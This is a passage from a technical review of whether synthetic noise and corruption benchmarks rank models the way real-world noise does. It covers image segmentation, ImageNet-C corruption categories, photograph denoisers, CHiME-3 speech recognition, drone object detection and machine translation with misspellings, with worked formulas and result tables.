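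Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They studied semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. All their models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in good weather. For the synthetic test, they applied the 15 corruptions to other Cityscapes images at severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for this task. For the real test, they used ACDC, the Swiss photographs of fog, night, rain and snow.

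The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assign to it is divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and the results are averaged over all classes. Pearson's correlation between the models' average mIoU on the 15 corruptions and their mIoU on ACDC was 0.759. It was slightly higher using each model's score on its worst corruption instead of the average. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather to compare models.

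### How general quality raises a correlation

Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues correlate effective robustness, the part of a model's score that its clean accuracy doesn't predict. Raw scores also reflect general quality, so they can correlate well even if a model's response to synthetic damage is unrelated to its response to real damage.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Write a model's synthetic score as q + u and its natural score as q + v, leaving out constants. Here q is its clean accuracy, u its effective robustness on the synthetic test and v its effective robustness on the natural one. If q, u and v vary independently across the panel, with standard deviations σ_q, σ_u and σ_v, the correlation between the two raw scores is

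r = σ_q² / √((σ_q² + σ_u²)(σ_q² + σ_v²))

Suppose the standard deviations are 6 points for clean accuracy, 4 for u and 3 for v. Then r is 36/√(52 · 45), or 0.74. That is almost the figure for street scenes, although no robustness transfers from synthetic to natural damage in this example. If the models in the panel are similar and their clean accuracy has a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same two tests give a correlation of 0.25.

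Both conclusions could therefore be true of the same models. A correlation of 0.74 would help a team choose a model, but in this example clean accuracy would help more. Its correlation with the natural score is σ_q/√(σ_q² + σ_v²), which is 0.89 for the varied panel and 0.55 for the panel of similar models. If no robustness transfers, the synthetic damage only adds irrelevant variation to clean accuracy, which the team has already measured.

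Judging the 0.759 requires knowing how well the models' clean mIoU predicts their mIoU on ACDC, which the main analysis by Agnihotri and colleagues doesn't test. A larger benchmark from the same group, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), gives some indication. It covers 76 trained segmentation models, and for those trained on ADE20K, a general collection of scenes, it reports some correlation between the clean score and the score on the worst corruption. The correlation is far from perfect, since some designs, such as DeepLabV3, performed badly on corrupted images. General model quality therefore probably accounts for part of the 0.759, but how much is unknown.

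Transformers also withstood the benchmark's corruptions much better than convolutional networks, the older type of image model. If transformers also do better in real fog and snow, this difference alone would raise the correlation for any panel that includes both types, but it would not help a team choose between two transformers.

### Different tasks, shifts and panels

The choice of measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the studies also tested different tasks. An ImageNet model names the main object in a photograph, while a segmentation model has to outline everything in a street scene. A corruption that hides small or distant objects may therefore do more harm in segmentation.

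The real shifts differ even more. ACDC shows ordinary streets in bad weather or darkness, and ImageNet-C imitates some of those conditions. Neither ImageNetV2 nor ImageNet-A, two of the natural test sets used by Taori and colleagues, is about weather, so there is no obvious reason why accuracy on synthetic snow would predict which models do well on them.

The choice of models may matter too. The segmentation models were all trained on the same street photographs and differ mainly in design. Taori and colleagues included many models with special robustness training, and training on corruptions similar to those in the synthetic test can raise a model's synthetic score without improving its natural one.

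### Snow, fog, frost and night

Agnihotri and colleagues also compared individual corruptions with individual conditions in ACDC. The last column of the table converts each correlation r into the share of model pairs that the two tests would put in the same order. The formula, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, assumes that the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Pearson's r | Pairs in the same order |
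|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

If scores followed a bell curve, the overall correlation of 0.759, which Agnihotri and colleagues call very strong, would mean that almost a quarter of model pairs were in the wrong order. This is equivalent to a Kendall's tau of 0.55, well below the 0.80 that Tuncer and colleagues required of synthetic speech. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve exactly, so the true share of misordered pairs could be higher or lower.

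Synthetic snow gives the best result, even though the corrupted pictures don't look like the real ones. Visual realism is therefore a poor guide to whether a synthetic benchmark will rank models correctly.

The result for night is poor because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so this compares overexposed daylight with dark streets. Darkening the pictures would be a fairer test, although it would still leave out headlights, reflections and the grain that cameras produce in poor light.

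The fog corruption at least imitates the right weather, but it adds haze without regard to distance. Real fog hides a car 100 metres away and leaves a nearby one visible. This matters in street scenes, where distant objects are also the smallest and hardest to outline. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* includes a newer fog corruption from a set that takes the three-dimensional scene into account, but uses it only to test object detectors, for which it has no real bad-weather photographs to compare.

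Surprisingly, frost predicts real fog better than synthetic fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the frost corruption, which lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the scene, may affect models much as fog does. But the result could also be luck. With 15 corruptions to compare, some will probably correlate with real fog better than synthetic fog does, and the best of them will look better than it really is. A team that wants to use frost in place of fog should first check it on real fog photographs that weren't used to choose it.

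### Sorting corruptions by their effect on models

If a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it measures, benchmark designers need another way to choose corruptions. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) groups them by whether training on one also improves robustness to another.

They start with three copies of the same small network, a ResNet-18. One copy learns only from clean pictures, one also from pictures with corruption c₁, and one also from pictures with corruption c₂. Let R(m, c) be the accuracy of model m on pictures with corruption c, divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. With m₀ for the clean copy, m₁ for the copy trained on c₁ and m₂ for the copy trained on c₂, the overlap score is

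O = max{0, ½ · [(R(m₁, c₂) − R(m₀, c₂)) / (R(m₂, c₂) − R(m₀, c₂)) + (R(m₂, c₁) − R(m₀, c₁)) / (R(m₁, c₁) − R(m₀, c₁))]}

Each fraction divides the gain from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the corruption being tested. Suppose the clean copy keeps 50% of its accuracy under pixel noise and 60% under blur. Training on noise raises these figures to 90% and 66%, and training on blur raises them to 58% and 84%. Noise training therefore raises the blur figure by 6 points, while blur training raises it by 24, a ratio of 0.25. Blur training raises the noise figure by 8 points, while noise training raises it by 40, a ratio of 0.20. The overlap score is the average of the two ratios, 0.225. A score near 1 would mean that training on either corruption protects against both almost equally well.

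Laugros and colleagues calculated this score for every pair among 40 corruptions, using 100 of ImageNet's classes. Each corruption then had a list of 40 scores showing which others it resembled, and a clustering program grouped corruptions with similar lists. The team increased the number of categories until the lists within a category had an average correlation above 0.5, which happened at six. Five of the categories make sense to people: spatial changes such as rotation, blurs, changes in lighting, fine-grained damage to texture, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixed group whose members overlap less.

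Laugros and colleagues then checked the categories on 21 other models, 15 with special training or design and six ordinary versions for comparison. They recorded how many points of accuracy each model lost under each corruption. Losses under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories.

A correlation of 0.10 is so weak that a model's accuracy loss under blur barely helps predict its loss under a colour change, even though both corruptions are synthetic. No single corruption can therefore measure robustness to synthetic noise in general, and a team that tests only with pixel noise will probably learn mainly about pixel noise and similar corruptions.

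### Balanced selections and the ImageNetV2 exception

Laugros and colleagues used the categories to build new benchmarks. For each of several designs, they drew 1,000 random selections of corruptions and correlated the models' average losses on each selection with their losses on five natural test sets. The average correlation was 0.67 with six corruptions from two categories, 0.69 with six from three categories, and 0.72 with one from each of the six categories. It reached 0.75 with eighteen corruptions, three from each category.

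Balancing the selection across corruption categories also helped. The team started with 12 corruptions spread evenly over the six categories, then swapped some so that a few categories dominated. The average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 for the most lopsided selections. Real changes in pictures usually affect several things at once, such as background, resolution and viewpoint, so a selection that mostly contains blurs puts too much weight on one of them.

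The next table compares the balanced selections of 18 with ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model changes its answer between slightly altered versions of a picture. The last column gives the lower and higher correlations for these two older benchmarks.

| Natural test set | What it contains | Balanced selections | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled an earlier model | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
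| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Hand-drawn sketches | 0.73 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles or on unusual backgrounds | 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| ImageNetV2 | A repeat of ImageNet's collection | 0.79 | 0.86 to 0.92 |

The balanced selections did better on artworks, sketches and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. This makes sense for the artworks and sketches, because they differ from photographs in colour and texture, and ImageNet-C has no corruption that mainly shifts colours. But the older benchmarks did clearly better on ImageNetV2, and Laugros and colleagues do not explain why.

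A possible reason is that ImageNetV2 contains hardly any new kind of damage. Clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted the ImageNetV2 accuracy of the ordinary models that Taori and colleagues tested, so it also largely determines how many points such a model loses there. A corruption benchmark can then predict that loss because its own losses follow clean accuracy. If that is what happened, the high correlations are little evidence of whether ImageNet-C can predict the effect of real noise.

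All the correlations in the table are also much higher than the conclusion of Taori and colleagues would suggest, even though both studies include ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. The measure probably explains much of this difference too. The table correlates losses of accuracy rather than raw scores or effective robustness, and a model's losses on two tests are both measured from its clean accuracy. Suppose two models both score 60% on a synthetic test and 65% on a natural one, but one has a clean accuracy of 75% and the other 80%. The first loses 15 and 10 points, and the second loses 20 and 15. Their losses rise together even though the models score the same on both tests. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that clean accuracies were comparable, but their models range from a ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt, and such models usually score at least ten points apart on clean ImageNet.

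The study also uses only 21 models, so a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. Comparisons between selections are more reliable than that interval suggests because they all use the same models. Still, the balanced selections have only a modest advantage, averaging 0.75 against 0.65 to 0.70 for the older benchmarks. None of the five natural sets isolates bad weather or poor cameras, so the study gives only indirect evidence about natural noise.

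### Real blur and photographs of photographs

Synthetic tests seem to predict natural robustness better when the synthetic damage closely matches the real damage. Laugros and colleagues cite a test of real blur from *The Many Faces of Robustness* by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), which they summarize as showing that synthetic blur is highly predictive of robustness to real blur. Blur is easier to imitate than fog. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light over its neighbours, and a program can do much the same to a finished picture, whereas fog depends on distances that the picture doesn't record.

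Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 image classifiers in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, from AlexNet (2012) to recent models such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Most of the 44 learned from pictures with captions. The natural-noise test uses recaptures, which are new photographs of ImageNet pictures shown on a screen or printed, with 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings for screens and 162 for prints. Like having people retype a question, recapturing introduces real errors, in this case from the camera and the room, without changing the content or the label.

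For the synthetic test, Wei and colleagues applied nine of the ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 2 and 4. They then tried to predict each model's accuracy on the milder recaptures, defined as the conditions where the models averaged at least 40% accuracy. They fitted the prediction formula only to real results from other model families. The table shows the average prediction error in points.

| Information used | Screen recaptures | Print recaptures |
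|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Clean accuracy, synthetic results and confidence | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The synthetic results therefore seem to add information that clean accuracy doesn't contain, which we could not infer from the 0.759 for street scenes. Some of the richer formula's advantage may come from the models' confidence on clean pictures, which it also uses.

Wei and colleagues mention rank correlations between synthetic and real results for only one measure, the confidence that a model loses on pictures it still gets right. They report that these correlations were similar whether or not they tracked individual pictures, but give no values. The prediction errors allow a rough estimate of how much the synthetic results help with ranking. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a model's predicted lead over a rival on screen recaptures has to be about 11 points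 for their order to be 90% certain from clean accuracy alone. With the synthetic results, the lead has to be about 6 points. For prints, the required leads are 15 and 7 points. The leading candidates' scores tend to be closer than that, so even the formula that uses synthetic results would often fail to separate them. Like calibration, that formula also requires real results for some models.

The study's main practical finding is that a model's performance on corrupted versions of pictures helps predict which pictures it will fail on. For each picture that a model classified correctly when clean, Wei and colleagues averaged the probability the model gave to the right answer over 18 corrupted versions. The 20% of pictures with the lowest averages contained 67% of a model's failures on the milder screen recaptures and 45% of those on the milder prints, compared with 58% and 36% for the 20%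 on which the model was least confident when clean. The 45% for prints is better than it looks, because models failed on so many prints that even a perfect choice of 20% would have found only 64% of the failures.

The prediction depends on the individual picture, not only on its class. When Wei and colleagues gave each picture the risk score of another picture from the same class, the probability of ranking a failing picture as riskier than a surviving one fell from 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints. Chance would give 0.50.

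Harmless changes such as flips, small shifts and slight rotations did little better than confidence on clean images, finding 60% and 37% of the failures. But these changes also caused fewer errors than the corruptions did, so the result may be due more to their weakness than to their type. Severity also mattered among the corruptions. For prints, which are harder than screens, the nine corruptions found 46% of the failures at severity 4 and 42% at severity 2. In the worst print conditions, where the models averaged below 20% accuracy, the synthetic scores barely predicted which pictures the models would still get right.

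A team with a small budget for real photographs could use this method to decide which pictures to recapture when looking for a model's weaknesses. The team should not rank several models on pictures chosen this way for only one model, because the selection would be biased against that model. For a fair ranking, it could recapture a random sample or choose pictures by a risk score averaged over all the models.

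## Real photographs and field recordings that overturned a ranking

Denoisers, which are programs that remove noise from photographs, are a clearer test case than image classifiers. For years, researchers ranked them on clean photographs with synthetic noise added. When two teams used photographs with real noise instead, an older method beat several newer ones that had outperformed it on the synthetic test.

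### The ranking on added noise

The usual test adds Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel independently, with a standard deviation of σ on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The denoiser then tries to recover the clean picture. Its score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the denoised picture and the clean one. Losing 1 dB means about 26% more squared error.

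BM3D, published in 2007, was the standard that newer methods had to beat. It searches a picture for small blocks that look alike and filters each group together. WNNM and NCSR also use similar blocks, with more elaborate mathematics, while TNRD learns its filters from 400 training pictures. *Trainable Nonlinear Reaction Diffusion* (2015), which introduced the version of TNRD quoted here, reports that TNRD beat BM3D by about 0.35 dB on 68 photographs. The paper calls this notable because few methods had beaten BM3D by more than 0.3 dB.

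### Two exposures of the same scene

Scoring a denoiser requires a noise-free version of each noisy photograph. In *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth (2017) obtained one by photographing each scene twice. A camera's ISO setting controls how much it amplifies the light signal. A low ISO with a long exposure gives an almost noise-free picture. Raising the ISO and shortening the exposure by the same factor gives an equally bright but much noisier picture. The resulting Darmstadt Noise Dataset contains 50 scenes from four cameras, ranging from a phone to a full-frame Sony.

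Even with a weighted tripod and an app that triggered the camera remotely, the two exposures never matched exactly. Clouds moved, lamps flickered, the shutter shook the camera slightly, and exposure times and amplification differed a little from the settings. Plötz and Roth masked moving objects by hand and wrote software to correct the rest. In tests on simulated pairs with a known true picture, the software raised the low-ISO picture's score against the truth from 43.1 dB to 53.7 dB. The best denoisers reach about 47 dB on the real photographs, so without the corrections the reference pictures could have contained larger errors than the denoised ones.

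### The scores on real noise

Plötz and Roth ran eight denoisers at three stages of the camera's processing: on raw sensor values, on raw values rescaled to make the noise equally strong everywhere, and on finished sRGB colour pictures. The next table gives the PSNR of six of the methods and, for comparison, the scores on added noise reported in *Trainable Nonlinear Reaction Diffusion*.

| Method | Added noise, σ = 25 | Real noise, raw | Real noise, rescaled raw | Real noise, sRGB |
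|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNRD (2015) | 28.92 | 44.98 | 45.69 | 29.92 |
| WNNM (2014) | 28.83 | 46.29 | 47.10 | 34.44 |
| EPLL (2011) | 28.68 | 46.34 | 46.85 | 33.51 |
| BM3D (2007) | 28.56 | 46.63 | 47.14 | 34.61 |
| NCSR (2013) | – | 42.86 | 47.06 | 33.81 |
| K-SVD (2006) | – | 45.53 | 46.86 | 36.55 |

(Real noise is weaker here, so only the order within each column is comparable.)

On raw values, the four methods with scores on both kinds of noise rank in exactly the opposite order on real noise as on added noise (Kendall's tau of −1). TNRD leads BM3D by 0.36 dB on added noise but trails it by 1.65 dB on real noise, which is about 46% more squared error. In sRGB, TNRD's output scores slightly lower than the untreated noisy pictures (29.92 against 29.98 dB).

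Plötz and Roth conclude that BM3D still outperforms the newer methods on real photographs. Their evidence is strong for the comparison with TNRD but weak for those with WNNM and NCSR. On rescaled raw values, BM3D leads WNNM by 0.04 dB and NCSR by 0.08 dB, or 1% to 2% of the squared error. When they converted the same results to sRGB before scoring them, WNNM led BM3D by 0.02 dB. They report no confidence intervals, and 50 scenes are probably too few to resolve such small differences. A team that rescales its raw data first could therefore use BM3D, WNNM or NCSR.

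The benchmarks differ in their pictures as well as their noise, which could explain some of the reversals. EPLL beats BM3D on the 68 photographs in the table, but BM3D beats EPLL by 0.3 to 0.5 dB on another common set of 20 pictures with added Gaussian noise. So their order on the Darmstadt photographs may have little to do with the noise being real.

The real-noise tests also rank the methods differently from each other. K-SVD, the oldest of the eight methods, comes first by almost 2 dB in sRGB but fourth on rescaled raw values. The two rankings order only 18 of 28 pairs the same way (Kendall's tau of 0.29), even though they come from the same photographs. A team therefore needs to know where in the camera's processing its denoiser will run, because a test that applies it at a different point can give the wrong ranking even with real noise.

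### How sensor noise differs from added noise

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel during an exposure varies at random. The variance of this number equals its average, so brighter pixels have more noise. The camera's electronics add noise that does not depend on the light. Plötz and Roth describe the total as

σ²(y) = β₁y + β₂

where y is the noise-free brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, β₁ sets how fast the noise variance grows with brightness, and β₂ is the variance that remains in the dark. For their Sony A7R at its lowest ISO, β₁ is about 0.00002 and β₂ about 0.00000001. The noise at half of full brightness is then about seven times as strong as at 1% of full brightness.

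A denoiser designed for added Gaussian noise takes a single noise level, σ, for the whole picture. Plötz and Roth gave the methods the average noise level of each section of a photograph. With an average, a denoiser tends to smooth away detail in dark areas and leave noise in bright ones.

TNRD may be especially vulnerable to this. Some of the functions it learns smooth weak local contrasts, which are probably noise, and sharpen strong ones, which are probably edges. If the noise in a bright area is stronger than the training noise, these functions could preserve or even sharpen it. Plötz and Roth did find that TNRD left much of the noise in their example pictures.

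The rescaling works because the noise grows in a predictable way. If β₂ is small enough to ignore, the standard deviation of the noise is √(β₁y). Taking the square root of every pixel value multiplies a small error by about 1/(2√y), and

√(β₁y) · 1/(2√y) = √β₁ / 2

which no longer depends on brightness. The transformation that Plötz and Roth used also accounts for β₂. It raised NCSR's score by 4.2 dB and BM3D's by only 0.5 dB, so most of NCSR's deficit on raw values came from this one difference between real and added noise. TNRD gained 0.7 dB, which left it well behind.

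Sensors also cut off values at both ends of their range. In a completely black area, noise can make a pixel brighter but not darker, so the average of many noisy pixels is too bright by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging pixels or repeated photographs cannot remove this error.

Further differences arise when the camera turns raw values into a finished sRGB picture. Each pixel on the sensor records only one colour, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so an error in one pixel spreads to its neighbours and to other colours. Denoisers that assume independent errors can mistake the resulting blotches for parts of the scene. This is probably one reason why every method except K-SVD and FoE, which is not in the table, scored at least 2.6 dB lower when it ran on sRGB pictures than when it ran on rescaled raw values and Plötz and Roth then converted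 the result to sRGB.

The noise in ordinary photographs is also weaker than in the synthetic tests. The average PSNR of the untreated raw pictures corresponds to a σ of about 2.7, whereas most researchers had tested with a σ of at least 10, or about 13 times the noise variance. Plötz and Roth regard the higher values as an unquestioned historical leftover. MLP, the neural network in their comparison, was only available trained for a σ of 10, 25 or 35, so its poor scores are partly due to a lack of training for weak noise. TNRD did not have this disadvantage, because Plötz and Roth trained ten versions of it for different noise levels.

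A more realistic noise generator can use the same formula. It draws a random photon count for each pixel, adds electronic noise and clips the result to the sensor's range. Plötz and Roth used such a generator to test their corrections, and the remaining differences between noisy and reference pictures were statistically similar to those in the real pairs. They did not rank the denoisers on its output, so it is still unclear whether better synthetic noise would have put BM3D first.

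### The earlier result from RENOIR

Anaya and Barbu (2014), in *RENOIR*, had already found BM3D ahead on real noise. They photographed 120 dimly lit scenes with two Canon cameras and a Xiaomi phone. For each scene they took a low-noise picture, then one or two noisy ones, then another low-noise one. They discarded the scene if the two low-noise pictures differed too much, since that meant something had moved or the light had changed.

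Earlier studies had reported that three of the six denoisers tested performed as well as BM3D or better on small greyscale images with added noise. On real photographs, BM3D averaged 36.4 dB, while those three averaged 35.1, 34.3 and 33.6 dB. BM3D also came first on each of the three cameras.

But the comparison favoured BM3D. Anaya and Barbu ran a version of it designed for colour images, while the other methods processed each colour channel separately. For four of the six methods, including BM3D, they chose the noise setting that gave the best results on these photographs. BM3D did best at σ = 50, but they tried its closest rival, opt-MRF, only at σ = 15 and 25. Opt-MRF did better at 25, and a version for stronger noise might have narrowed the gap.

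The Darmstadt dataset removes the colour advantage, because Plötz and Roth had every method process the channels separately. They also point out that the RENOIR pairs are slightly misaligned and differ in lighting. When they corrected only the brightness in their own data, as RENOIR does, errors in neighbouring pixels were about five times as strongly correlated as after the full set of corrections.

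RENOIR's noise is much stronger than that of the Darmstadt photographs, with an average σ between 12 and 19 depending on the camera. BM3D's advantage over newer methods therefore isn't limited to weak noise.

Fitting the noise formula to a camera can also give inaccurate results. Anaya and Barbu tried an existing program that estimates β₁ and β₂ from a single noisy picture. It underestimated the noise in bright areas by about 40%, probably because it treated errors in neighbouring pixels as independent. Estimates that also used the low-noise pictures did not have this problem.

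The denoisers in both studies date from 2015 or earlier, and the learned ones were trained on added Gaussian noise, so their ranking can't be carried over to current methods. Anaya and Barbu expected that learned denoisers could do better after training on real pairs.

### Speech in buses, cafés and streets

The CHiME-3 dataset allows a direct comparison of noisy speech recorded in the field with simulated noisy speech. For the field recordings, twelve American speakers read newspaper sentences to a tablet with six microphones on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside streets. The simulated recordings combine clean recordings of such sentences with background noise from the same kinds of places. There are 1,320 test recordings of each kind.

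Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, reviewed published results on this dataset and ran further experiments. They found that most methods for cleaning up and recognizing speech performed consistently on real and simulated recordings, and that most could benefit from simulated training data. The exception was minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamforming.

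A beamformer combines the signals from several microphones to strengthen sound from one direction. An MVDR beamformer combines them so that the speaker's voice passes through unchanged and all other sound is as quiet as possible. This requires an accurate estimate of how the voice reaches each microphone. If the estimate is wrong, the beamformer suppresses part of the voice as noise.

Real recordings make that estimate difficult. Speakers and tablets moved, some microphones failed, and the microphones differed in sensitivity by as much as 5 dB at certain frequencies. A simulation that leaves out some of these problems will make MVDR look better than it is. The CHiME-3 simulation also tracked the speaker's position with the same algorithm as the challenge's standard speech-enhancement program. This overlap resembles the earlier problem of tests that favour models built like the generator,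 but nobody has shown that it caused the MVDR result.

The Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory (2016) combined several beamformers with filters that clean up their output. Neural-network filters gave the lowest word error rates on simulated speech, with 10.8% on the final test set, but a beamformer called MaxPower did best on the real recordings. A team with only the simulated test would have picked the neural filters. These results cover only one group's methods, so they don't contradict Vincent and colleagues' finding that most methods behave consistently.

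### Drone pictures with generated scenes

A 2026 comparison by Zhi and colleagues of models that find objects in drone photographs also had mixed results. Their synthetic pictures were made by using an image generator to create or alter what the pictures show, rather than by adding noise to clean photographs, so the study provides direct evidence about synthetic test scenes but only indirect evidence about noise benchmarks.

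In one test, models had to find debris on roads. To make the synthetic set, the generator added debris to real drone frames, and people then checked the results and marked the objects. The synthetic set has 200 images and the real set has 76. The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of debris that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Model | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False detections per picture, real | False detections per picture, synthetic |
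|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

The four models rank in the same order on the synthetic and real sets. By the bootstrap test described earlier, three of the six pairs are preserved, none is reversed and three are unresolved. The preserved pairs all involve Gemini, which came first in all 10,000 resamples of each set. These results therefore support choosing Gemini but are weak evidence for the order of the other three. When Zhi and colleagues drew random subsets of 76 synthetic pictures, to match the size of the real set, the full order matched the real one in only 71% of them.

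The other test used four detectors trained on VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs. Zhi and colleagues compared the detectors' average precision, which measures how accurately they find and outline objects, on 1,610 real VisDrone pictures and 446 synthetic ones.

| Detector | Average precision, real | Average precision, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
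| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

Faster R-CNN drops from first place to last, which reverses three of the six pairs and gives a tau of 0. The detectors score within 2.2 points of each other on the real pictures, and Zhi and colleagues did not calculate uncertainty intervals for this test, so some of the detectors' order on those pictures could be due to chance.

The two sets also show different scenes. The synthetic pictures depict fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescues and street vending, and came from a different generator than the debris pictures. Zhi and colleagues compared them with 194 real pictures of the same five kinds of scene and found that the synthetic ones had far too few small objects. In the synthetic fishing, parking and rescue pictures, about 1% of objects or fewer were as small as the smallest quarter of objects in the real pictures.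 If Faster R-CNN is relatively good at finding small objects, this shortage could have kept it from first place, but Zhi and colleagues did not test that explanation. Running the four detectors on the 194 real pictures would help show whether the order changed because the pictures were synthetic or because they showed different scenes.

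## Training experiments with models that have already seen the test's noise

TNRD, the denoiser that beat BM3D on added noise but lost to it on real photographs, had learned its filters from pictures with added Gaussian noise. The synthetic test used the same kind of noise, while BM3D needs no training. Any noise benchmark can favour a model trained on similar noise.

Suppose model B leads model A by D points on both synthetic and natural noise. A's developers then train it on the output of the test's noise generator, which adds gₛ points to its synthetic score and gₙ points to its natural one. A moves ahead on the synthetic test if gₛ is larger than D, but it only becomes the better model for users if gₙ is larger than D. The synthetic test therefore picks the wrong model whenever

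gₙ < D < gₛ

This can't happen if the training helps equally on both kinds of noise. The best-known training experiments are in machine translation, and their results seem to conflict on whether gₙ is close to zero.

### Opposite results in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk trained a translation network that builds each word from its letters. For each type of noise, they made one noisy copy of the training text. They put a wrong-key typo in every word, swapped two letters in every word of four or more letters, or inserted a human misspelling wherever their look-up table had one. The human misspellings also count as synthetic, but they are the closest thing to natural noise in this experiment. The results table gives some of the German-to-English scores in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

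| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Wrong keys | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Swapped letters | 32.7 | 34.8 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Wrong keys | 32.9 | 10.1 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled words and wrong keys | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Human misspellings | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 34.6 |

Training on wrong keys raised a model's score on wrong keys by 26.9 points and lowered its score on human misspellings by 0.1. The model trained on human misspellings scores 20.7 points higher than this model on those misspellings, but on wrong keys it scores even lower than the model trained on clean text. A test with wrong keys would therefore reverse the order of these two models, whereas in most of the earlier experiments, models that far apart kept their order.

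The 34.6 is probably inflated for the same reason as the 33.3. The German look-up table has only about 3,400 wrong forms, and the program used them to replace 37% of the 4 million training words, so each wrong form appeared in training more than 400 times on average. The test's wrong forms came from the same table.

A network's design can give it the same kind of advantage without any noise in training. Belinkov and Bisk also built a network that averages the letters of each word and so ignores their order. It scores 27.5 on fully scrambled German words, where the ordinary network scores 1.0. On human misspellings, however, it scores 9.4 and the ordinary network scores 14.0.

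To see what the generators had missed, Belinkov and Bisk classified about 40 of the German misspellings. Of these, 34% were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were omissions, such as "sebst" for "selbst". The rest included wrong verb forms, transposed letters and added letters. With so few examples, the true share of either main type could be from a fifth to a half. None of the generators dropped letters or imitated pronunciation.

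Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues found the opposite in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They left 60% of the training words clean, deleted a letter from 10%, inserted one in 10%, randomly replaced one in 10% and swapped two in the last 10%. The two German experiments compare as follows.

| | Belinkov and Bisk | Karpukhin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
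| Synthetic errors in training | Swaps, scrambled words, wrong keys | Deletions, insertions, replacements, swaps |
| Training words with an error | All, or all of four or more letters | About 40% |
| Noisy training text | One fixed copy | New errors on every pass |
| Network | Recurrent, reads letters | Transformer, reads letters |
| Misspelled words in the test | 40% | 39% |
| BLEU on misspellings, clean training | 14.0 | 12.5 |
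| BLEU on misspellings, best synthetic training | 15.6 | 23.3 |

### Why the translation results differ

The test sets can't explain much of the difference in German. Both teams used the same collection of transcribed talks, misspelled about the same share of words, and got similar scores from models trained on clean text. (In French and Czech the shares of misspelled words differ more, so the scores are harder to compare.)

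The types of error in the training text explain the difference best. Karpukhin and colleagues kept the network the same and removed one error type at a time from their training mix. Without deletions, the score on human misspellings fell from 23.3 to 15.0. It fell to 18.8 without insertions and 20.2 without replacements, but only to 23.1 without swaps. If each removal took out the same amount of noise, the amount alone can't explain such different drops.

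The results also agree where the two studies overlap. In Karpukhin and colleagues' experiment, training on swaps alone added 1.6 points, and training on random replacements alone took away 0.5. Belinkov and Bisk's best synthetic training, on scrambled letters and wrong-key typos, also added 1.6.

Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, so the network has to recognize patterns in unexpected positions. Random deletion also reproduces some errors that people make for other reasons, such as "Trozdem", a phonetic misspelling of "Trotzdem" that drops a "t". The lower noise rate and the fresh errors on every pass may also have helped, but neither team varied them separately.

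So gₙ depends on whether the training noise covers the errors people make. Karpukhin and colleagues don't report scores on synthetic noise, so gₛ is unknown. Their experiment is good evidence that noise training can help with human misspellings, but it can't show whether a synthetic test would measure that help correctly.

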